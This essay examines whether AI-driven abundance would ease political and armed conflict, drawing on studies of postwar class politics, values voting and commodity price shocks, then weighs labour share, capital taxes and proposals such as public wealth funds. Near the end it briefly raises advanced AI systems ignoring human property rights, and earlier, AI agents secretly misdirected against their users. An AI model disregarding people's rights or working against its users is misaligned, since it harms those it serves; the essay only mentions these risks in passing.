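The law may have to deal with AI agents before philosophers agree about their minds. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal entity for them called an A-corp, and accepts that successful A-corps would accumulate resources. One objection is that this would speed up human disempowerment. The paper replies that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and suggests redistributing money to people who lose their jobs and finding political remedies for other losses of power. Kulveit and colleagues,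 however, expect political remedies to weaken.

### What people would still have

People in democracies don't need a job to vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote in large numbers. This is good evidence that people can keep political influence after employers stop needing them. But today's pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, in states that still depend on those workers, so the evidence isn't conclusive. The argument also applies only to democracies, and L Rudolf L puts the share of people living in liberal democracies at about 13% of the world's population.

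Voters may not use their power as economists expect, either. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers displaced by technology often turn to right-wing populists even though their material interests favour redistribution, and why welfare payments don't prevent this. It looks for an explanation in what work gives people besides pay. If that is right, even generous payments would not make up for the whole loss, and recipients might not vote to protect them.

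Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, whereas in history people have noticed what a technology was doing to them and organised against it. He thinks serious upheaval could come even before the most advanced AI does, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank.

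Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they fear that AI surveillance would let a government stop protests before they had any effect. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems help quell it. If Jedlička is right, people have a better chance of keeping control, but they would have to fight for it, which counts against the expectation that AI will reduce conflict.

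AI could also help citizens directly. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer might get excellent legal advice for a few cents, and a residents' group could check a 2,000-page budget in an afternoon. This would partly answer the worry that AI-written laws will be too complicated for people to follow. AI helps less if the landlord and the council have better systems, or if the company that supplies the tenant's adviser has reasons to favour the landlord. Carvalho notes that users could find it hard to prove that someone had handicapped or misdirected their AI agents. The tenant also needs a court that will enforce her rights.

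The remaining reply is that generosity comes to require very little sacrifice. Small amounts of it might survive competition for a long time, though critics often assume they would not. Suppose two states each grow by 20% a year if they reinvest everything, and one of them gives 1% to its people and so grows by 19.8%. After 50 years, the generous state's economy would be only about 8% smaller than its rival's. That gap would not be ruinous, though it could matter in a close arms race.

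But a government that needed nothing from the recipients could stop paying at any time, so L Rudolf L and Carvalho both want people to secure protections while they still have leverage. Carvalho would use competition law to limit economic control as well as high prices, choose some legislators by lot, and have advanced countries outside the United States build their own AI systems.

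## What happened to conflict as countries grew richer

Rich countries have already had a slower version of the growth that optimists expect from AI. People in Britain, France and the United States are several times richer than their great-grandparents were. They still argue, but about different things, and they seldom kill each other over their disagreements. Class politics, moral disputes and political violence have changed in different ways since 1945, so evidence that growth calmed one of them is weak evidence about the other two.

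### A truce between classes

Suppose a factory pays 70 in wages and earns 30 in profit. If output stays the same, a 5% pay rise costs the owners 3.5, or nearly 12% of their profit, and they will probably resist. If output grows by 5%, wages and profit can both rise by 5% without anyone having to decide whether the original split was fair.

After the Second World War, American officials tried to build an international order in which they hoped growth would take the place of class struggle, abroad as well as at home. *The politics of productivity* (Maier, 1977) traces their plans to an inconclusive struggle between supporters and opponents of business in the United States before and during the New Deal.

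Susskind (2024) points out in *We Must Change the Nature of Growth* that hardly any politician or economist talked about pursuing growth before the 1950s, partly because nobody could reliably measure an economy until the 1940s. Growth then paid for social insurance and other ambitious programmes, and it promised to make everyday politics easier because everyone could benefit from it.

For a while, growth did ease political conflict. The economist Robert Lekachman (1976), writing in Partisan Review, described it as an annual dividend that gave something valuable to everybody except the groups that usually lost out in America, such as Black people and Puerto Ricans. He wrote that the calmer climate also forced radical unions and socialist parties in Europe and Japan to drop or soften their plans to nationalise companies and tax away inheritances. The Cold War probably contributed too, by making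 radical programmes look suspect.

By 1960 two American sociologists thought the easing of class conflict might last. Daniel Bell argued in *The End of Ideology* that the major political ideologies of the nineteenth century had lost their influence over Western intellectuals, most of whom now accepted a welfare state and a mixed economy. In *Political Man*, Seymour Martin Lipset argued that Western democracies had solved the basic political problems of the industrial revolution. He expected classes to keep competing in elections, but no longer over ideology.

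Both forecasts were narrower than Bell's title suggests, because they concerned conflict between workers and owners. Bell had also noticed that young intellectuals were restless and found the moderate consensus dull.

### The late 1960s

The calm ended while the economy was still booming, so a slump can't explain the conflict of 1967 and 1968. The American economy grew by roughly half between 1960 and 1969, and unemployment stayed below 4% from 1966 to the end of the decade. *The Electoral Politics of Growth Regimes* (Hall, 2018) dates the postwar era of modernisation in rich democracies from 1950 to 1970, and the turbulent period after it to the 1970s.

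In July 1967, 43 people died in riots in Detroit, the centre of the American car industry. Many of the rioters belonged to the group that Lekachman said had missed the dividend, so an optimist could argue that growth did not calm them because it had not reached them. That argument is harder to make about the students who marched against the Vietnam War. Many of them came from comfortable families and objected to the war, not to their share of government revenue.

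France had both kinds of dispute at once. Students began the protests of May 1968, but millions of workers then went on strike, and the settlement raised the minimum wage by 35%. This was traditional class politics, and it came after more than a decade of very fast growth. Strong growth can make workers bolder as well as more content, since a worker who can easily find another job has less to fear from striking.

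Lipset and Bell still seem more accurate about class than about other conflicts. Lekachman reports that when George McGovern ran for president in 1972 on redistribution and heavy inheritance taxes, polls suggested that these proposals cost him votes among factory workers and their wives. Few people would say that American politics lacked passion that year, but voters were passionate about other issues.

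### The old quarrel and a new one

Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty (2021), in *Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right*, tracked this change using voter surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020. In the 1960s, the best-educated tenth of voters were 15 percentage points less likely than everyone else to support left-wing parties. The gap closed by about five points a decade and reached zero in the 1990s. By 2015–2020, the best-educated tenth were 10 points more likely to vote left.

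The effect of income changed much less. The richest tenth were also 15 points less likely to vote left in the 1960s, and the gap is still about 10 points today. These figures compare otherwise similar voters in the 12 countries with the longest records. Without that adjustment, the income gap fell further, from nearly 20 points to about 5, because well-educated people tend to earn more. The left now attracts a highly educated elite, called Brahmins in the paper after India's priestly caste, while the right still attracts high earners.

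Gethin and colleagues compared party platforms using a database that sorts the sentences of election manifestos by subject. On economic questions, such as regulation and welfare, the distance between left and right has hardly changed since 1945. On questions such as immigration, law and order, the environment and traditional morality, it has grown a great deal since the 1970s. Anti-immigration parties went from 4 points more conservative than average to 20, and social democratic parties went from almost exactly average to about 5 points more liberal.

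Critics who say that growth shifted conflict to new subjects are therefore only partly right, because parties kept the old argument about money and added one about values. The new argument may also be partly about money, since immigration and environmental policies affect wages, rents and fuel bills. For this reason, Gethin and colleagues warn against treating these disputes as purely moral.

These trends also don't prove that wealth was the cause. All 21 countries became richer over the period, but they also expanded their universities, admitted more immigrants and became less religious. Educated voters have shown no clear move to the left in only two of them, Ireland and Portugal, and Ireland is not a poor country. Those two are also where the parties differ least on sociocultural questions.

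### Why richer voters may care more about moral issues

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart made the best-known argument that wealth did matter. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he proposed that people who grow up with plenty take it for granted and turn to what he called post-materialist values, such as free expression and a say in decisions. He surveyed people about which goals their country should put first, and classed those who chose order and stable prices as materialists and those who chose free speech and more say for citizens as post-materialists.

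He expected these values to spread as younger generations replaced older ones. Voting records don't fit that forecast well. Gethin and colleagues found that the gap between young and old voters in support for the left has, on average, hardly changed since the 1950s. Young voters do favour green parties, but in France, Austria, Spain and Finland they are also more likely than older voters to choose anti-immigration parties. The larger change happened within generations, as voters born after the 1940s divided by education.

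This counts against the idea that affluent generations will come to agree, but counts less against the idea that they argue more about values, because two people can both consider immigration the most important issue and want opposite policies.

Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) tested that second idea more directly in *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*. They asked 1,198 American voters for their opinions on five economic issues, such as health care and taxes, and five social ones, such as abortion and free speech. Each voter then divided 100 points among the ten issues based on how much each issue would influence their choice of candidate.

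Richer voters gave more points to the social issues. Between the lowest income bracket (below $10,000) and the highest (at least $150,000), the weight on each social issue rose by 1.1 points, or 13%, from a base of 8.4. Across all five social issues, that is a rise from 42 points to about 47, so even voters in the top bracket gave slightly more than half their points to economic issues. Religion made a bigger difference than income, with the most religious voters giving each social issue two to three points more than the least religious.

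If the same pattern held far beyond the survey's incomes, making everyone 100 times richer would move about 9 of the 100 points from economic issues to social ones. Social issues would then outweigh economic ones for the average voter, but economic issues would still get nearly half the points. This extrapolation is as shaky as the earlier one from income to happiness, because it too doesn't separate the effect of having more money from the effect of having more than others.

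Enke and colleagues separate the effects of relative and absolute income in a model. A voter's satisfaction is (1 − *w*) × M + *w* × P, where M measures how well policy suits her finances and P how well it suits her values. Which economic policy suits her finances depends on her relative income, since people near the top lose from redistribution and people near the bottom gain. The weight on her values, *w*, rises with her absolute income.

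Suppose a cleaner considers one party 3 points better for her finances and the other 2 points better on abortion. If *w*, the weight she gives abortion, is 30%, she votes for the first party, which leads by 2.1 to 0.6. Now suppose everyone's income rises so much that *w* reaches 70%. She is still near the bottom of the income distribution, so the first party still offers her the better tax policy, but it now loses by 0.9 to 1.4. General abundance could change votes in this way even if voters keep the same views on each issue and the parties keep the same programmes.

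It is less obvious why *w* should rise. An extra dollar matters less to a richer person, but she also has more dollars at stake. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, these two effects cancel out, and a 5% tax reduces everyone's satisfaction by the same amount. Wealth alone would lead people to vote more on principle only if the value of an extra dollar fell faster with income than it does in the logarithmic case. Enke and colleagues leave the reason open and assume that the weight rises.

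If values are a luxury, as the authors assume, rich people with liberal morals should vote against their economic interests more often than poor people with conservative morals, whose support for Republicans puzzles many commentators. In two large American datasets, the rich liberals did so more often, by more than 20 percentage points. All of this evidence is correlational, and the authors call their extension to long-run growth tentative. They also admit that the extension fits the rich liberals better than the poor conservatives, because the poor conservatives' incomes didn't rise.

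More attention to values could also make it harder to agree on how to divide money. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) studied messages that combine a moral stance with economic advice. It found that hearing the moral stance changed how voters responded to the economic argument, with little effect in the other direction. A voter who dislikes a politician's view of abortion may therefore reject a tax plan that would make her better off. Gethin and colleagues similarly suggest that the divide between educated and high-earning voters may help explain why rising inequality since the 1980s hasn't led to more redistribution. If so, voters could reject Musk's cheques in an election decided mostly by other issues.

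### Does growth make people more generous?

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman gives a more hopeful account in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge their standard of living against their own past and against the people around them. When most people are clearly doing better than they used to, they worry less about how they compare with others. They become more tolerant of minorities, more willing to help the poor and more committed to democracy. When incomes stagnate, they become defensive and look for someone to blame.

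Much of Friedman's evidence is historical. The United States passed its great civil rights laws in 1964 and 1965, during a long boom, while German democracy collapsed in a depression. He concedes that the American response to the Great Depression doesn't fit the pattern, since the New Deal was generous in the worst economic conditions of the century. An exception this large weakens the evidence because there are so few cases.

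The 1960s can support both Friedman, who points to the Civil Rights Act, and his critics, who point to the marches, beatings and riots that surrounded it. Growth may have made white Americans more willing to accept Black Americans' demands, but it didn't prevent the struggle over them. Friedman's argument is about how generously a society settles its disputes, which could matter more to the people involved than how many disputes it has.

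Friedman can also explain the recent fights over immigration by slower growth rather than affluence. Polarisation on sociocultural questions grew from the 1970s onwards, just as growth slowed in most rich countries and inequality began to rise. On his account, voters turned on outsiders because their own lives had stopped improving, while on Inglehart's they had the leisure to argue about identity. Educated voters moved steadily to the left at much the same pace through good and bad economic decades, so that trend doesn't show which explanation is right.

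If Friedman is right, getting richer calms people, but being rich does not. AI could keep incomes rising for a while, perhaps on a scale nobody has known. But once incomes levelled off, however high they were, people would have only their neighbours to compare themselves with, and the competition for rank that Hirsch described could resume. The transition could also go badly. A laid-off accountant whose income falls by half is worse off than before, even if average incomes double.

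### Why rich countries have so few civil wars

The optimists have better evidence on violence. *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2008) cites figures showing that civil wars affected more than a third of developing countries between 1946 and 2005 and killed over 10.1 million people. Rich democracies had almost none. Researchers usually count a conflict as a civil war once it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. The Troubles in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades but fewer than 500 in the worst year, so they fall below that threshold. The civil war Musk predicts in Britain would have very little precedent among countries that rich.

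However, countries at peace may be rich because they are at peace. War destroys crops, closes factories and drives away investors. Honest courts and competent officials could also make a country both rich and peaceful, in which case money without them might do little to bring peace.

If income does prevent civil war, it may be because richer states are stronger, rather than because their people are more content. James Fearon and David Laitin argued in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003) that income mostly reflects the strength of the state. A rich government has roads into the hills and police who know the villages, so rebels are unlikely to survive long enough to start a war. On this reading, people in a rich country could have equally deep grievances but little chance of rebelling successfully. AI could similarly strengthen states through the surveillance that worries Amodei and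 Carvalho.

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of income on conflict by studying income changes that war could not have caused. Edward Miguel and colleagues used rainfall in Africa, where drought lowers farmers' incomes, and found that conflict became more likely after growth fell. World commodity prices offer another test, since a village in Colombia can't affect the world price of coffee.

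### Coffee, oil and the price of a fighter

Extra income could reduce violence or increase it. When wages are higher, people give up more pay if they leave a job to join an armed group. But more wealth also means more to steal. Dube and Vargas use a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó to predict which effect should be larger.

Suppose a district has 100 workers, who can either farm or join a militia that steals from everyone. The share of all income the militia can take is the square root of its membership divided by 50, so each extra member adds less than the last. A militia of 9 can take 6%, and one of 25 can take 10%. Workers keep joining until a militiaman gets no more than a farmer keeps after the thefts. If the owners of land and machines earn the equivalent of 50 wages, workers stop joining at 9 members, when a farmer and a militiaman each end up with 94% of a wage.

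If every income in the district rises tenfold, the militia stays at 9, because farming and stealing both pay ten times as much. If only the owners' income rises, from 50 wages to 150, the militia grows to 25. In this model, the militia's size depends on how much there is to steal compared with what honest work pays, not on growth itself.

Dube and Vargas (2013) studied conflict in about 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005. The price of coffee, which takes many workers to grow, fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003, and wages fell in the places that grew it. According to the 2008 draft of the study, the price drop led to 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more attacks by right-wing paramilitaries and 6% more casualties in the average coffee municipality, relative to places that grew no coffee.

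Oil production needs expensive equipment but few workers. The price of oil rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by an extra 13% in the average municipality that produced oil and 27% in the average one with a pipeline. Local governments received more oil revenue, and armed groups tried to take it. The mayors of six oil towns gave a paramilitary group control of more than half their budgets. Thieves also drilled many holes in the main pipeline.

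Dube and Vargas also checked whether farmers had switched from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, because the switch itself might have caused violence. Satellite images showed no extra coca planting in coffee areas. They found the same split between farm goods and natural resources for six other exports, including bananas, sugar, coal and gold.

In *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020) searched more than 3,300 records and kept 46 studies that used changes in world prices as natural experiments. Across all commodities, price changes had no effect on armed conflict on average, but that average combined effects in opposite directions.

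| Commodity | Number of estimates | Average effect in these studies | Average effect expected more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand, such as river diamonds | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 | +0.003 |

Each number is the change in conflict, in standard deviations, when the price rises by one standard deviation. Even a small number can mean a large change in conflict, because prices can move a long way. Blair and colleagues calculate that the 190% rise in coffee prices between 1993 and 1998 would have cut attacks in the coffee areas of Peru and Colombia by 55%. In the last column, which allows for real differences between places, the effect of farm prices is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some of the exceptions make sense. In one study, higher banana prices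 worsened conflict where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms did.

These studies mostly cover smaller conflicts, and for a time full civil wars seemed to be an exception. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, attributes this to how an earlier study measured prices. That study weighted each crop by its recent share of a country's exports, but those shares can change when farmers expect conflict. With fixed weights, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices cut the chance of a civil war starting by about 30% in 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007.

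### Is AI more like coffee or oil?

If AI raises ordinary workers' wages, the evidence from coffee suggests that it would make armed conflict less likely. If it mostly enriches the owners of machines while wages stagnate or fall, as many economists who forecast a lower labour share expect, its effect would be more like that of oil, which made conflict more likely. In Colombia, the source of the surplus mattered more than its size, whereas Drexler's and Altman's hope that a very large surplus will calm everyone depends on size mattering most.

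Government cheques might not discourage fighting the way wages do. A farm worker has to give up his wage to join a militia, but he could fight and still collect a cheque, unless the government found out and stopped it. In the model, a payment that everyone receives whether or not they fight wouldn't change the size of the militia. In reality it would probably shrink it, since a man who can feed his family comfortably has less reason to risk being shot. I find this the most persuasive part of the optimists' case, but the model leaves it out because it assumes people care only about money.

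AI also differs from oil in ways that favour peace, since it is harder to steal piece by piece. A study of 132 countries that Ciccone cites found that rising oil prices made conflict worse in countries with a lot of oil on land, but reduced it in countries with a lot of oil at sea, where rebels can't easily reach it. Fenced data centres in countries with strong armies look more like offshore platforms. But AI would still be worth capturing whole. The likelier danger would be a coup, or a president who refuses to leave office, and studies of guerrilla attacks offer little guidance on either.

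The comparison is also limited because the countries in the studies that Blair and colleagues pooled are on average only 40% as wealthy as the world overall, and the studies measure what happens soon after a price changes. None of them covers a hundredfold rise in incomes or an army that could replace its soldiers with machines. They are most relevant to countries where rebels already recruit poor young men. If wages collapsed there, perhaps because AI and robots in rich countries took over work that these poorer countries used to do for export, the result could be bloodshed even while the world overall grew richer.

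### Can supply take the heat out of politics?

Klein and Thompson, two American journalists, brought the hope that societies can outgrow conflict by getting richer back into mainstream politics with *Abundance* (2025). They argue that the United States has made it too difficult to build homes, clean energy and public transport, often through rules that well-meaning liberals wrote. The book opens by imagining a 2050 in which AI has shortened the working week and people share its profits.

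In *The Abundance Debate We're Not Having*, the political scientist Henry Farrell reads Klein and Thompson's book as mainly asking whether Americans could solve their problems by increasing supply. He takes it to imply that the central problem of American politics is the scarcity that fuels conflict, not conflict itself. On this view, people would be less dissatisfied if they had enough housing and other necessities of a good life, as opposed to cheap consumer goods.

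The postwar decades support the idea that abundance eases class conflict. A tenant who spends half her wages on rent has good reason to resent her landlord, and she would have less reason if her city built enough flats. Klein and Thompson are right to emphasise housing over gadgets, because cheaper televisions have done little for people who can't afford to live near their work.

But someone usually has to win a political fight before supply can increase. Homeowners who want to protect their view or the price of their house will oppose new flats. Susskind describes how the tradeoff between growth and the climate eased in Britain. A 2008 estimate put the cost of cutting emissions by 80% at 2% of GDP, while by 2020 the official estimate for eliminating them altogether was 0.5%. Solar power had become about 200 times cheaper, after two decades in which governments used taxes, subsidies and regulations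 to push companies towards clean technology. Cheap solar panels made the argument about the climate easier, but governments had to start acting while the panels were still expensive.

Increasing supply would do much less to resolve the culture war. Building a million homes won't change anyone's mind about abortion, and if Enke and colleagues are right, a tenant who no longer worries about her rent may give abortion more weight when she votes. She may also be much happier and far less likely to take up arms. Advocates could honestly argue for abundance on both grounds without claiming that it would help her get on with her neighbours.

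## Who would receive the surplus?

New flats help a tenant only if she can afford the rent, which most people pay out of their wages. She therefore can't tell whether she will be better off from a forecast of how much AI will add to total output.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year and has a labour share of 60%, so workers receive 60 and the owners of capital receive 40. AI then raises output to 1,000 but cuts the labour share to 10%. Workers now receive 100 and owners receive 900.

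In this case, an optimist will say that workers are two thirds richer and nobody has lost anything, while a critic will say that owners, who used to receive less than workers, now receive nine times as much as workers do.

If output grew tenfold but the labour share fell below 6%, workers would receive less than their original 60. Slower growth would raise that threshold. If output only doubled, any labour share below 30% would leave them worse off.

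Preventing such losses could be cheap. Suppose the labour share falls to 1%, so workers receive 10 and owners 990. A tax of about 5% on owners' income would bring workers back up to 60. Restoring their old 60% share would take a tax of about 60%. Growth makes it easy to protect workers' living standards, if someone is willing to collect the tax, but people can still fight over how to divide the rest. (Many people are both workers and owners, through a pension or a house, but ownership is far more concentrated than work.)

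Cheap production doesn't guarantee a large surplus. If AI cuts the cost of making a film to a tenth and people then watch ten times as many, they spend as much on films as before and have no more left for anything else. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) therefore defines abundance by the resources used to satisfy demand for a good, rather than by its unit cost. The film example needs only arithmetic, but the paper's proofs have not yet had a final manual check, and Song discloses extensive use of AI in the work.

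### When machines replace workers

Machines have made workers more productive for centuries without taking over their share of income. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025. A third hammer adds little for a carpenter with two hands. As owners accumulate hammers, each one brings in less income, while carpenters earn more because they are scarce relative to hammers. Robots that needed no carpenters would break this pattern, since they could stay useful however many there were.

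Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 2% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulating capital raises the labour share when the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1.

The table shows what happens to the economy of 100 when each worker has 100 times as much capital and nothing else changes. Output follows a standard formula, 100 × (0.4*k*<sup>*r*</sup> + 0.6)<sup>1/*r*</sup>, where *k* is capital per worker relative to the start and *r* is 1 − 1/elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes 100 × *k*<sup>0.4</sup>. The amounts are rounded.

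| Elasticity of substitution | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 166 | 164 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 631 | 379 | 252 | 60% |
| 2 | 2,116 | 276 | 1,840 | 13% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4,060 | 60 | 4,000 | 1% |

Workers gain in the first three rows, including the one where their share falls to 13%. They receive more in total in that row than in the first, where their share is nearly 100%. So a falling labour share doesn't have to mean falling wages.

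The table leaves out the danger that better machines could push down wages, because it adds more machines without improving them. If an AI system could do a bookkeeper's whole job for $2 an hour, an employer who cared only about the books would have no reason to pay a bookkeeper more. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect wages in fully automated jobs to fall to the cost of the machine, but wages to rise for people whose work is essential and hard to automate.

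Most evidence puts the elasticity below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. But all those estimates come from economies that needed human workers. Trammell said in a later interview with Patel that even in American computer and electronics production, capital receives only about half the income once you count the work that went into the parts and machines. In this sense, he added, nothing has yet been completely automated. If he is right, we can learn little from past estimates about a supply chain that needs no workers.

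### Could the owners end up with nearly everything?

Trammell and Patel take their title from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong in the past, when accumulating capital raised wages, but that AI will probably make it true.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's wealth benefited equally from automation, income inequality would rise to about the level of wealth inequality.

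But people own different kinds of wealth. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which don't help produce chips or robots. Company shares stand to gain much more, and their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

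Inequality might also keep rising. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, one growing by 8% a year and the other by 10%. After a century, the second is more than six times as rich. Today a poorer family can catch up through a well-paid job or a new company, but it couldn't if machines did all the work and ran the companies.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to limit inequality. One country could not easily impose it alone, because investors could put their money elsewhere. If they responded to a tax rise by sending all their new investment to a second country, they would have twice as much capital there as in the first in about a decade at a return of 5%, or in no more than a year at a return of 100%.

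The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a rising capital share could stop at 70% or 80% instead of reaching 100%. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, new machines must earn at least 33% a year to be worth building. For capital to keep growing faster than labour income indefinitely, new machines would have to keep earning that much, however many already existed. Faster progress may also raise the required return, because it makes existing chips obsolete sooner.

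Albrecht's second objection is that workers could end up paying the tax. Suppose savers insist on 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, savers will fund only projects that earn at least 10%. Firms then have fewer machines, and the people who work with machines earn less. A global tax would stop owners from moving their capital, but they could still choose to save less.

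How much this matters depends on how much workers still earn. In the economy of 100, a 5% tax on owners' income raises 2. The government could give that to workers, but a wage fall of just over 3% would cancel the benefit. In the economy of 1,000 with a 10% labour share, the same tax raises 45, and wages would have to fall by 45% to cancel the benefit. These calculations leave out any fall in owners' income, but they suggest that Albrecht's warning applies more strongly to the next few years than to the world Trammell and Patel describe.

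### Would people still pay for people?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson questions whether ownership would matter. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, whether or not they own the robots. Like Musk's forecast, this leaves out people with no income to spend. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz responds to a similar faith in markets by arguing that prices could fall and quality could rise while people without enough capital still starved.

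Thompson's better argument, which the economist Alex Imas also makes, is that people will keep paying for human involvement. Thompson thinks it is inconsistent to assume that envy will survive abundance but that this preference won't.

Imas, who now directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment that offers some evidence for this preference. People paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a human artist's print much more than one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the price of the AI print didn't change. Imas thinks the buyers wanted a connection with the artist, and he expects patients to want something similar from the doctor who delivers a diagnosis.

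Patel doubts that this demand could sustain the labour share. A barista might spend her wages on a haircut, but she will also buy machine-made goods, and that money goes to the machines' owners instead of to workers who might buy coffee. Unless the owners pass it on to other people, each round of spending leaves less for human workers.

Trammell adds that people tend to underestimate how many new goods machines will provide. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have predicted that once people had enough yoghurt, yurts and horses, they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people came to want things nobody in 1400 could have imagined, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

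Satiation therefore affects workers as well as consumers. If people tire of what machines make, they will have more money to spend on one another's work, and workers may keep a large share of income. If AI keeps inventing things people want, the labour share could fall towards zero while people still want more. Musk's forecast assumes that people will have all they want and won't need to work, but by this reasoning the two may not happen together. Imas says the data needed to predict which outcome will occur don't exist yet.

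### Which transfers would keep working

Growiec and colleagues examine how different ways of sharing the gains would fare as AI improves. Their rule is that income eventually goes to the scarcest essential input to production.

While AI is only a tool, or can do some essential tasks but not others, human work is the scarce factor. The AI industry may take a large share of income for a while, but inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level. Once AI can do every essential task, computers and robots become the scarce factor instead, and the share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital approaches 100%.

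They also consider a world in which AI systems own a growing part of the economy and people live off the rest. They note that their "own humble redistribution policies" would become irrelevant if AI systems ignored human property rights altogether. Mowshowitz thinks this possibility undermines most of the debate, since he sees little reason for such capable systems to keep respecting those rights. The verdicts below assume that AI systems will respect them.

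| Policy | Effect on income inequality after full automation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital | Lower, and ownership is more equal too | People must not be able to sell their shares |
| Tax on capital or computing hardware, paid out as a basic income | Lower | Owners can move capital abroad or press for smaller payments |
| Permits to build computers and robots, with the proceeds paid out | Lower | Governments must cap and monitor construction |
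| Tax on energy or land, paid out as a basic income | Somewhat lower | The tax base may be too small |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as a basic income | Somewhat lower | It misses output that machines use to build more machines |
| Tax on the use of AI, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged in the long run | AI software's share of income shrinks |

A basic income does little for equality by itself. Giving everyone 10 leaves the gap between an income of 5 and an income of 100 at 95, so the effect on equality depends on who pays for the basic income. The payment also has to grow with the economy, since 10 is a tenth of an output of 100 but only a hundredth of 1,000. A share of capital grows automatically, which is one reason Growiec and colleagues prefer it.

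Their conclusion that taxing AI use would work poorly is less certain than their other conclusions. It depends on AI software becoming plentiful and therefore earning little, while the hardware it runs on stays scarce. But their framework leaves out market power. If two or three companies controlled the best systems and kept prices high, software could continue to earn a large share of income, and a tax on it would remain useful. Even by their account, such a tax could reduce inequality in the short run, perhaps by more than a tax on capital.

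### What the developers would do

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) comes close to proposing universal basic capital. Its main proposal is a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI's growth. According to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*, AI companies would provide part of the initial money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses. OpenAI also proposes shifting taxes from wages towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour.

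Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI's plan includes fast-response safety-net programmes. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that these programmes would start automatically and that Altman called OpenAI's paper a starting point, not a prescription.

A fund would have to be enormous to replace wages. Paying $10,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans costs $3.4 trillion. At a return of 5%, that requires a fund of $68 trillion, more than twice what the country produces in a year. But if AI made companies ten times as valuable, a fund that already owned $6.8 trillion of their shares would be large enough. This is a strong reason to start early, while shares are relatively cheap and nobody knows how large the gains will be.

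Altman now prefers such collective ownership to fixed cash payments alone. In May 2026 he also suggested "universal basic compute", which would likewise give people a stake in what AI produces (Knight 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). By Growiec and colleagues' reasoning, this is better than cash because computing hardware is likely to stay scarce. Giving people a stake also suits OpenAI, since voters who own part of the industry may be less willing to regulate it.

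In "Policy on the AI Exponential" (2026), which Knight quotes, Amodei says that if AI displaces many workers and permanently reduces the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could fund a universal basic income.

Musk would have the federal government issue the cheques. In a post of 17 April 2026, reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, he again argued that they wouldn't cause inflation. Even if he is right, printing money for the cheques would still take goods from some people and give them to others, though it would make the redistribution less visible. In the earlier example of 1,000 loaves, suppose a few owners have the only $100 and can buy all the bread. If the government then prints $900 for everyone else,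 the owners can buy only 100 loaves.

### Paying for it

Musk's cheques would be unaffordable today. At $50,000 a year for each American, they would cost $17 trillion, more than half of national output. If the economy grew tenfold, they would cost less than 6% of output. Bostrom and colleagues also found that a small share of a much larger output would be enough. Mowshowitz agrees, provided that people stay in control and can enforce the tax.

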